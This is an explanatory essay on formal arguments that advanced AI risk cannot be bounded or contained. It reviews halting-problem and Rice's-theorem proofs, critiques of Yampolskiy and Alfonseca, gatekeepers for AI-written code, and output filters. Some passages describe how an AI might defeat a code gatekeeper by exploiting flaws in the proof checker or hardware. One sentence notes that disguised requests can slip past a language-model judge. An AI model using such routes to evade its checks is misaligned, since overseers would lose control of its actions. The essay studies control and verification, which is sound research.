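# Formal arguments that advanced AI risks cannot be bounded or contained

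## What it means to bound or contain the risk

Some researchers argue that nobody can put a reliable limit on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, however carefully people build and test the AI. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far outdo them. Their arguments, which are formal or aim to be, draw on computability theory (the study of what programs can and cannot compute), statistics, probability over long periods and evolutionary reasoning. Critics mostly accept the theorems but deny that they support such a strong conclusion.

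Much of the disagreement comes from wording. "Safe AI is impossible" can mean that no program can check every AI system, that no test can establish whether a system is safe, that disaster will eventually happen, or that no safe design exists. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

### Upper bounds and containment

To put an upper bound on risk is to show that, under stated assumptions, the probability of catastrophe over a stated period is no higher than a given number. In a hypothetical example, someone might show with 95% confidence that an AI system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction before 2050, provided that nobody alters the system after testing. Changing the event, the period, the confidence level or the assumptions changes what the number means.

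The event is usually extinction. But as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone, and an upper bound on the risk of extinction doesn't limit the risk of those. The period matters because small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 10,000 each year, if the years are independent, comes to about 1 in 100 over a century. The level of confidence describes the method used to calculate the bound. A statistical method with 95% confidence gives a true upper bound in at least 95% of the cases where people apply it properly, and may give a false one in the rest.

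How low a bound on risk can be often depends mainly on how likely its assumptions are to be true. Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of one in a million, but the theory behind the calculation has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong. If nobody knows anything about the risk in that case, the engineer can only bound the total risk at about one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure.

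Containment means keeping an AI system from causing harm outside limits set for it, whether by isolating it, checking it first or supervising it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. An operator who prevents all harm by never switching the machine on does not meet this definition, because harmless actions are blocked too. The paper's proof therefore does not rule out the weaker goal of avoiding disaster by a method that also turns away many harmless systems.

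### Terms from computability theory

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. The standard model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. That symbol and the machine's current state determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one step left or right, and which state it enters next. Computer scientists generally accept that whatever an algorithm can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. A theorem about Turing machines therefore applies to programs in every programming language.

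A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm always stops and gives the right answer for every program, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Turing's example of an undecidable question was the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, a much broader result now known as Rice's theorem. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

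*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) cautions that Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, so it does not apply to questions about the program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The paper also distinguishes undecidable questions from those that would only take very long to answer. A question about one fixed, finite system is decidable, even if answering it would take more computing than anyone will ever have.

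A verifier is a method that passes or rejects systems. It is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it passes every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by passing everything. Useful verifiers are usually sound but reject some safe systems. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

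Anyone can check a program that puts the number 7 in memory, returns it and stops, because it has only two instructions and they do nothing else. Pérez-Acle points out that a simple test of the code recognises every program of this form, whatever the number, so one method correctly checks an infinite family of programs. This is consistent with the results of Turing and Rice, which show that for every method, there is a program it fails on. The stronger claim that there is a single program on which every method fails is false, because for any given program, one of two very short algorithms gives the right verdict: the one that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe".

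It can be hard to know whether a particular program is safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Searches have found no exceptions up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so no feasible test run would show the program performing the forbidden action, but nobody can certify that it is safe until someone proves the conjecture.

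Worst-case results like Turing's and Rice's show that some instances of a problem are hard or impossible, but not how common those instances are. Pérez-Acle tried to measure this on 2.2 million small, randomly drawn programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one, excluding programs whose status the simulation could not settle. The hard cases are typically programs written to defeat the checker. This is reassuring for ordinary software but less so for a superintelligence, which might write such programs itself. Random strings of instructions are also a poor sample of AI systems, and Pérez-Acle draws no conclusion about deployed agents from them.

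### Four claims and what would prove them

With their quantifiers written out, the claims are these:

- No universal checker: for every checking method, there is at least one system that it misjudges or never finishes judging.
- No ceiling from evidence: for every finite body of evidence and every ceiling below certainty, some hypothesis fits the evidence and puts the risk above the ceiling.
- Eventual catastrophe: for every advanced AI system that keeps running, the probability that it has caused a catastrophe tends to 1 as time goes on without limit.
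- No safe design: every possible advanced AI system is unsafe.

A proof that no universal checker exists must show either that for any checker there is a system it fails on, or that a working checker would solve a problem already known to be undecidable. Such a proof exists for the class of all programs, but it contains no probabilities, so it does not quantify the risk from any system.

The claim that evidence cannot bound the risk takes more to prove. Its defender must define what counts as evidence, then describe a rival hypothesis that predicts the same observations but a higher risk. The harder step is to show that no reasonable assumption rules out the rival. Engineers routinely bound failure rates by making assumptions, for instance that conditions in use will resemble conditions in testing. The main dispute is whether such assumptions are reasonable for advanced AI. Even a complete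 proof would show only that we cannot put an upper limit on the risk, which could still be zero.

The claim that catastrophe will eventually happen is a claim about hazard, the probability of catastrophe in one period given that none has happened before it. A proof would need a lower bound on the hazard in each future period, and these bounds must not shrink too fast. It would then follow that catastrophe is asymptotically certain, meaning that its probability tends to 1 over time. Asymptotic certainty is weaker than logical necessity. A fair coin tossed forever will land heads at some point with probability 1, but an endless run of tails is logically possible, and any finite number of tosses may all land tails. Asymptotic certainty also doesn't determine when catastrophe will happen. At a constant hazard of one in a million per year, catastrophe is asymptotically certain, but its probability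 within a century is about 0.01%.

The no-safe-design claim is the strongest and the easiest to refute, because a single safe design would disprove it. A proof would need definitions of "advanced" and "safe" under which no advanced design, including those nobody has thought of, could be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that such claims cover every possible mind, including human minds, and that some humans are nice. Roman Yampolskiy quotes the passage in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

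Whether eventual catastrophe would rule out a safe design also depends on what "safe" means. It would if "safe" means zero risk for all time, but bridges and vaccines would also fail that test. A design could still be safe if the word means a risk below one in a million over a century.

The first and last claims are also hard to reconcile. If every advanced system were unsafe, a checker for advanced systems could answer "unsafe" every time and always be right. Rice's theorem likewise applies only when some programs are safe and others are not, so nobody can use it to conclude that the absence of a universal checker means no system is safe.

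### A short history

For decades after Turing and Rice, programmers dealt with undecidability by checking only restricted kinds of program, for uses such as train scheduling. In 1993, specialists in software reliability separately argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the very low failure rates required of aircraft software. Neither the checking methods nor the 1993 argument was developed with AI in mind.

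Alfonseca and colleagues made the connection in 2016 with a proof based on the halting problem and published a journal version in 2021. Their discussion is more cautious than their title. They wrote that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war, yet feel confident for practical purposes that none will. They found it "not obvious" that a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, and said that computability theory cannot answer the question.

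Yampolskiy (2020) argued that nobody had published a proof that advanced AI can be controlled, even in principle. The paper studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, and grants that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is easy to verify and fully controllable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen theorems and conjectures and sorts them by mechanism: limits on deduction, in the tradition of Turing; limits on induction, where a finite stock of experience fits many models; indistinguishability, where different causes produce the same data; trade-offs; and problems that need too much computing. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees. Those results don't rule out a ceiling of one in a million on the risk. The survey's table of what has been proved lists the uncontrollability of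 AI with the qualification "under degenerate conditions".

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, reached a more drastic conclusion from the physical needs of machines, and Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, restated his argument in terms more familiar to AI safety researchers. One commenter replied that these were at best reasons to think the problem unsolvable in practice, not as a matter of logic. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict corporate AI development. That may be right, but it concedes that the problem might not be necessarily unsolvable.

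Work on these arguments picked up in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building only finite systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replied in June 2026 that this makes it possible to check one fixed system at one moment, but gives no general way to check what the system turns itself into next. Pérez-Acle's paper on rulebooks came out in November. By then, prominent mathematicians had become involved. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September, partly to put discussion of extinction risk on a better theoretical foundation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why he joined its advisory panel while still unsure how worried to be.

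### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy holds that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that AI researchers have skipped this step. SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) reports the policy he drew from this complaint, that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. His description of normal practice is doubtful. Program verification is undecidable in general, but people have built useful verifiers by accepting that they will reject some safe programs.

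*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal version of the demand, arguing that the burden of proof should shift to AI developers. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full proof of harm should not block protective measures. It also borrows a reason from a dissenting judge in New Zealand's case over nuclear tests, who said that the party creating the threat may hold most of the information about it. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, go further and reject any assurance that is merely probabilistic. They also say that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs. Together, these two claims set a test that nothing could pass, so the test amounts to a ban, which may be wise but needs its own arguments.

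Yudkowsky remarked that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." A claim that no safe design exists therefore requires a proof that covers all designs. Yudkowsky also distinguished two uses of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", and said he meant the second. Yampolskiy aimed to provide the first, and repeated that aim in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. Public claims have since become stronger. SciTechDaily quotes Yampolskiy as saying of a safe superintelligence that "no such design is possible", and the description of *Don’t Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, speaks of a "mathematical impossibility". Both phrases assert that no safe design exists, whereas the theorems so far show only that there is no universal checker.

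Each camp tends to put the burden of proof on the other. When *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter insisted that a first AI could make its successor extremely robust, and Ellen replied, "The burden of proof is on you." The dispute arises partly because the phrase covers two questions, what to believe and what to permit. The lack of a proof that control is possible is no evidence that it is impossible, but what to permit depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

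People seem to disagree mainly about the second question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI made on a long-running interview podcast. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. If recovery is possible, developers can reasonably go ahead and gather evidence by trial and error, a method that would not work if a failure were irreversible. Theorems about checkers don't show whether recovery is possible.

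The best-known estimate in the dispute is Yampolskiy's own, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, gives as a 99.99% chance of doom. The same article gives estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who offers such figures is making "a wild guess". Three months earlier, the headline of VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%, which implies a chance of survival ten times higher than 99.99% does.

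The reported estimate lacks some of the four parts of a bound. Axios gives no period or assumptions for it, and notes that people use "doom" for anything from extinction to a loss of control over society. The formal claims do not supply the estimated probability. The lack of a universal checker does not imply any probability, and the lack of a ceiling would leave the size of the risk open. Eventual catastrophe would give a limit of 1 but no date. Only the claim that no safe design exists would come close, and it would still need premises about whether people will build such a system and what it would do to them.

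## The halting-problem argument that containment cannot be computed

The best-known formal argument against containment starts from Turing's halting problem. If an algorithm could tell in every case whether a program will do harm, it could also tell in every case whether a program will stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

Suppose a program, H, solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can also serve as an input, even to the program itself.

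A second program, G, can then contain H. When G receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H reports that the program would stop, G goes into an endless loop. If H reports that the program would run forever, G stops.

The contradiction appears when someone runs G on its own text. If H reports that G will stop, G loops forever and H is wrong. If H reports that G will run forever, G stops and H is wrong. Since H was supposed to be right about every program, no such H exists. The argument doesn't depend on how H works. Any candidate for H has a corresponding G that it misjudges, so faster hardware or a cleverer method would not help.

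People can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If such a method existed, people could run it alongside the program, and eventually either the program would stop or the method would confirm that it never will. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

### From halting to harm

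Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether a program will harm humans when it runs on a given input. The second is to block the program if it would cause harm and let it run otherwise. The second is simple once the first is done, so their proof is about the first.

The argument uses a program that first carries out an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. It assumes that the computation itself is harmless because it is sealed off from the outside world. The program is therefore harmful exactly when the computation stops, since only then does it reach the second step.

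Suppose a checker could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones. To find out whether a computation stops, someone could write a program that runs the computation and then does something harmful, and give that program to the checker without running it. The program would be harmful exactly when the computation stops, so the checker's verdict would show whether it stops. The checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it cannot exist.

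The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies to every kind of checker. They say that a checker would have to simulate the program it judges, but the proof doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't true in general. If a program contains no harmful instruction, a person can tell it is safe just by reading the code.

Rice's theorem shows that a better definition of harm wouldn't avoid the problem, as long as the definition concerns what programs do and some programs meet it while others don't. Suppose a silent program, one that runs forever without doing anything visible, has such a property. Some other program must lack it. We can then build a program that silently carries out an arbitrary computation and, if the computation stops, behaves like the program that lacks the property. The new program has the property exactly when the computation runs forever, so an algorithm that decided the property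 would decide halting. If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The harm proof is the special case where the property is never harming anyone.

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem only rules out an algorithm that can sort all possible programs into superintelligent and not. People can still test a particular machine by giving it a set of hard problems and a deadline, and counting how many it solves.

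### Must a superintelligence be an arbitrary program?

The theorem so far concerns the class of all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine and the world it responds to are arbitrarily complex. They argue that the machine must therefore be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its language must include at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing such a machine is incomputable.

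The argument also works for a single known machine, if that machine carries out whatever program it receives as input, including any harmful operations. No algorithm can decide for every input whether this machine will do harm, because the inputs include all the two-step programs in the proof. But the proof requires only that a superintelligence *can* simulate any program, not that it will carry out any program it receives. If engineers removed the harmful operation from the obedient machine, it could still compute anything computable, but it would do no harm on any input. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the harmful operation is present. Their assumption does not exclude machines that have the operation but whose design guarantees that they never use it.

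The main published criticism is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It argues that engineers need to predict only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones, and that they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It compares this to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to compute for reasons.

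The strongest form of the objection is that designers can run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They would then need one program that is both useful and provably safe, rather than a checker for all programs, and Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule out such a program. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, agrees that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that "might as well have arrived from outer space", but says that fortunately this is not the task.

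Alfonseca and colleagues defend the impossibility argument by saying that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They think people will want superintelligent machines to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which rule out such restrictions. But a program can be general in what it computes and still have limits on what it does. CSER points out that researchers have proved an operating system correct, even though operating systems run whatever programs their users load. The proof is about the operating system itself, so nobody had to predict all the programs it would run.

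In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy replies that designers could in theory choose a safe program, but he doubts that they will. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference might draw more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop up to 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he argues, they would have at most a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

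The estimate assumes that each researcher has some chance of building the first AGI, although the resources for building one are much more concentrated than that. The argument also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, it means that the checker must handle every possible program, including those written to defeat it. A system built by people who care little about safety may well be dangerous, but it isn't arbitrary in that sense, and the theorem doesn't show that nobody could check it. Yampolskiy may be right that developers won't bother to choose a provably safe design, but that would be a problem with their priorities rather than a limit on what can be computed.

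A third reply, that nobody knows how to write the proof, seems to me the best, though it has the least to do with Turing. Yampolskiy quotes a researcher who points out that no complete physical model of the world exists for predicting the results of an agent's actions, and that people would have to redo the proof for every new version of the code. CSER doesn't dispute the practical difficulty, and accepts that AI programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

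The journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper is more careful than the preprint. In 2016 they wrote that containment is impossible in principle, and in 2021 they limited that claim to "total containment". They added that people have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so at best we could judge whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Publicity for the paper was less cautious. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan calls the containment algorithm "unusable".

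Even if a checker must make some errors, the theorem allows it to be sound, meaning that it never passes a harmful program and errs only by blocking harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines that write more symbols before stopping than any others with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify them for every number of states. When the paper came out, mathematicians had identified busy beavers only for up to four states, and they suspected that the five-state one was a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it was. People can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, though this five-state case took decades.

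### When the AI writes the programs

When an AI writes new programs as it works, designers have less freedom to choose, because people must judge code they didn't design. Pérez-Acle studies this case. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read and test the code with no time limit, and the rules never change. But it must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

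Suppose a program must never perform some forbidden action. If a program breaks this rule, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. A gatekeeper can therefore confirm every violation eventually, but it can't confirm every case of compliance. A program that carries out an arbitrary computation and then performs the forbidden action complies exactly when the computation runs forever, and no method can confirm that in all cases.

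An example is the program that performs the forbidden action only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle tested it with time limits from 10 steps to a million, and it passed each time. In the longest run, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004. Pérez-Acle also tested a similar program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million. The test caught that program at step 1,001, but it cannot detect a forbidden action that would happen after the time limit.

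The second rule is about confidentiality. A program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and whatever it publishes must be the same in both cases. A gatekeeper can't always confirm a leak by running the program with each secret and comparing the outputs, because a run that has published less than the other may only be slower. Pérez-Acle describes a program that immediately publishes a 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first carries out an arbitrary computation and publishes a 0 only if that computation stops. This program leaks the secret if and only if the computation runs forever, so no method can confirm every leak. No method can confirm every case of compliance either, because a program that publishes the secret once an arbitrary computation stops is compliant if and only if the computation runs forever.

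The third rule is that a program must eventually answer every request. Here too, the gatekeeper cannot in general confirm that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it. One program runs an arbitrary computation before answering anything, so it breaks the rule exactly when the computation runs forever. Another numbers its requests and, on request *n*, runs the computation for *n* steps. It loops forever if the computation has stopped by then and answers otherwise, so it follows the rule exactly when the computation runs forever.

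Pérez-Acle proves that these failures have a common source. Certificates can establish a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of what a program has done can show that the program meets it, whatever the program does later. "Has published a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never performs the action" and "answers every request" do not. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want a universal, checkable guarantee to require things that programs visibly do. Such a guarantee is limited, because a program can publish its signed statement and then do something terrible.

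A sound gatekeeper, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, must also fail to certify infinitely many safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of them. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can't issue the certificate, because doing so would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is about as long as the gatekeeper's code. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple gatekeepers. None of the gatekeepers certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps. These programs have no practical use, and the theorem does not show that a sound gatekeeper must reject a program that people want.

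### The price of a time limit

Real systems don't run forever, and with a time limit all three rules become decidable. We can find out whether a program performs the forbidden action within a million steps by running it for a million steps somewhere it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right, including reading the code, can be much faster in the worst case.

The proof adapts Turing's proof about the halting problem. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". A checker that finishes well within the time limit is therefore wrong about this program. A checker can be right only if it takes nearly the whole time, because the program then has no time left to act on the verdict.

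Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checking methods, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including running the program for half the time, searching its code for the forbidden instruction and flipping a coin. Randomness doesn't remove the original barrier either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right at least two thirds of the time on every program, there would also be an ordinary algorithm that was always right.

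Questions about a fixed, finite machine are also decidable, but answering them may be impractical. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, and a checker that went through a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about machines of a given size must have nearly as much memory as they do, or more.

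An upper bound on risk also covers a limited period, so undecidability doesn't rule one out. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Running a small program in isolation for the full period may be a good way to check it. That doesn't work for an AI system that acts in the world, because its behaviour depends on what people and other machines do, and nobody can run the next few decades in advance. A bound for such a system would have to come from a proof about its design or from statistical evidence. The time-limit theorem doesn't exclude either, because it applies only to checkers that are right about every program.

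### What a gatekeeper can still do

The gatekeeper needs a list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. Other safe programs can be on the list or left off, so the gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this job if and only if some such list is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a method that can confirm every program on the list is enough.

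Several existing systems work along these lines. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Ethereum, a platform for running programs on a shared ledger, limits how much computing each transaction can use. Other systems monitor a program as it runs and block forbidden actions as they arise, so they don't need to predict what the program will do. AI classifiers can quickly judge whether code is safe, but for some programs they must give a wrong answer or none. Pérez-Acle notes that when one AI model audits another's code, the guarantees are empirical rather than universal.

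An AI trying to defeat a gatekeeper that requires proof-carrying code can write programs whose safety nobody can determine, but the gatekeeper will reject them. To get a harmful program through, the AI would have to find a flaw in the proof checker, in the statement of what is forbidden, or in the hardware. These are serious but ordinary engineering problems, and the halting problem doesn't make them insoluble.

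A cautious list can leave out many safe systems, though. Pérez-Acle examined every possible system of a very simple kind with three to five states, using the crudest list available, which includes only systems with no forbidden action anywhere in them. The list never included an unsafe system, but the share of safe systems it included fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For confidentiality, the share on a similar list fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods would include more, since exact classification is possible for systems this small.

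Pérez-Acle's simulations measured how often a simple time-limited test misses unsafe programs. They used 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, the miss rate fell to 2.9% with a 16-step test and 0.2% with a 32-step test. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample.

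The confidentiality test, by contrast, kept wrongly rejecting between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, however long it ran beyond 64 steps. It rejected 5,433 of them at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer whenever the test stopped. Running the test longer will never fix this error, although the test errs on the side of caution.

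Pérez-Acle does not claim that rules of finite length are useless, since each of the three rules can be stated briefly and exactly in ordinary arithmetic and lacks only a procedure for checking it. Pérez-Acle also does not claim that AI agents in use today fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and gives no probability of harm. The forbidden operation in the proofs, Pérez-Acle notes, is a specified event, not a model of harm. Specifying which events count as harm is a separate and perhaps harder problem.

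### From "unverifiable" to "uncontrollable"

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. He treats it as one part of a larger case that also draws on limits to how well people can predict, explain and verify what an advanced AI does. The case rests on the sound principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another unsolvable problem. The question is whether controlling an AI requires solving the problems that the theorems show to be unsolvable.

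He begins with four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because a workout would do them good.

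Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. An AI ordered to disobey will disobey whether or not it follows the order. This shows that no machine can follow every order, but the limit has nothing to do with intelligence, since a very simple machine that accepted the same order would have the same problem. A machine that replies that the order contradicts itself and waits for another is under control in any sense that matters for safety. Brcic and Yampolskiy may have had such cases in mind when they listed the uncontrollability of AI as proved "under degenerate conditions".

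Yampolskiy objects to delegated control because it puts the AI in charge instead of people. He regards the two intermediate kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But this partly follows from how he defines control. He compares humanity under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, whose parents care for them well but don't take orders from them. People might have good reasons to reject such a life, but it isn't a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Yampolskiy also says that losing control doesn't necessarily mean existential risk.

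The argument about prediction is that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that people can't predict every decision, and safety usually doesn't require them to. For example, nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than any human, but a programmer can make sure it never plays an illegal move by having it choose only from a list of legal ones. Yampolskiy allows that people may be able to make better-than-random statistical predictions about a superintelligence, which would be a start on estimating its risk.

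He argues that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He adds that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. But people rely on many things that no one fully understands, such as large computer programs, by understanding the parts that matter for a particular purpose. To show that an AI can't open a certain valve, an engineer may need to understand the valve's lock and very little about the AI. This approach has a real problem if the AI can persuade people to open the valve or find another way to do the same damage, but the limit on complete understanding doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

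His argument about verification again relies on the absence of a universal checker. He quotes a researcher who writes that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a set of rules. That result depends on the words "general" and "absolutely", but the claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable requires it to hold without them.

The other limits also rule out something perfect: predicting every decision, explaining every decision with complete accuracy, or verifying every possible agent. Controlling one particular system well enough to keep the risk low doesn't obviously require any of these, so the principle about unsolvable subproblems doesn't apply. Adding more limits of this kind might make control look harder, but it doesn't prove that a good approximation is impossible.

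Yampolskiy writes that for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If anything short of a perfect guarantee counts as failure, the theorems do rule out success, at least for any method that must handle every possible program. But this premise is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and no theorem supports it. He also doesn't hold to it consistently. Elsewhere in the same paper he describes a compromise between capability and control that could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", and he ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

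## Systems simple enough to check, and systems that change themselves

Even if no checker works for every program, designers can choose to build only programs that some checker can handle. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI. Engineers would first prove that a few parts are safe and that a few ways of combining them preserve safety. Any system built this way would then also be safe, and there are infinitely many such systems.

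### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues call a system safe if its outputs always satisfy a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns yes or no. They assume that a judge that captures what people want already exists, and they admit that writing one is the main difficulty in practice.

They also require every system to halt after a finite number of steps. Standard neural networks do this because they have finitely many layers, each of which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is always *L* bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and use the judge to evaluate each output. Safety is then decidable, but the method is infeasible because even a 300-bit input, enough for about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values.

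Machines that always halt avoid undecidability only if their inputs are also limited in length. Suppose the Goldbach program received a single even number to test, instead of searching through them all. It would halt on every input, but it would be safe on all of them only if the conjecture is true.

Melo and colleagues propose a less demanding method, running the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the judge accepts. Their example is a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. A last step raises any number below 0 to 0 and lowers any number above 1 to 1, so the output is always a valid probability. This is true for a network of any size, and nobody has to understand the network to know it.

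Filtering takes extra computing, and the default answers may be less useful. It also protects only against what the judge can detect. People have obtained forbidden answers from language models by disguising the request as an acceptable one and decoding the answer afterwards, and a judge given only the disguised text may approve it. The closest existing systems, which companies use to block harmful outputs from language models, have judges trained on examples, so they come with no proof.

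Loops make a system harder to check. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so operators set a maximum length. An AI agent runs the model inside another loop, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again, and this loop may never end either. Even if a judge approves each output separately, the whole sequence may do harm that no single step does.

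To restore the guarantee, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a goal with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter works whatever the agent's goal is, but the penalty works only if the trained agent pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is what Melo and colleagues wanted to guarantee by other means.

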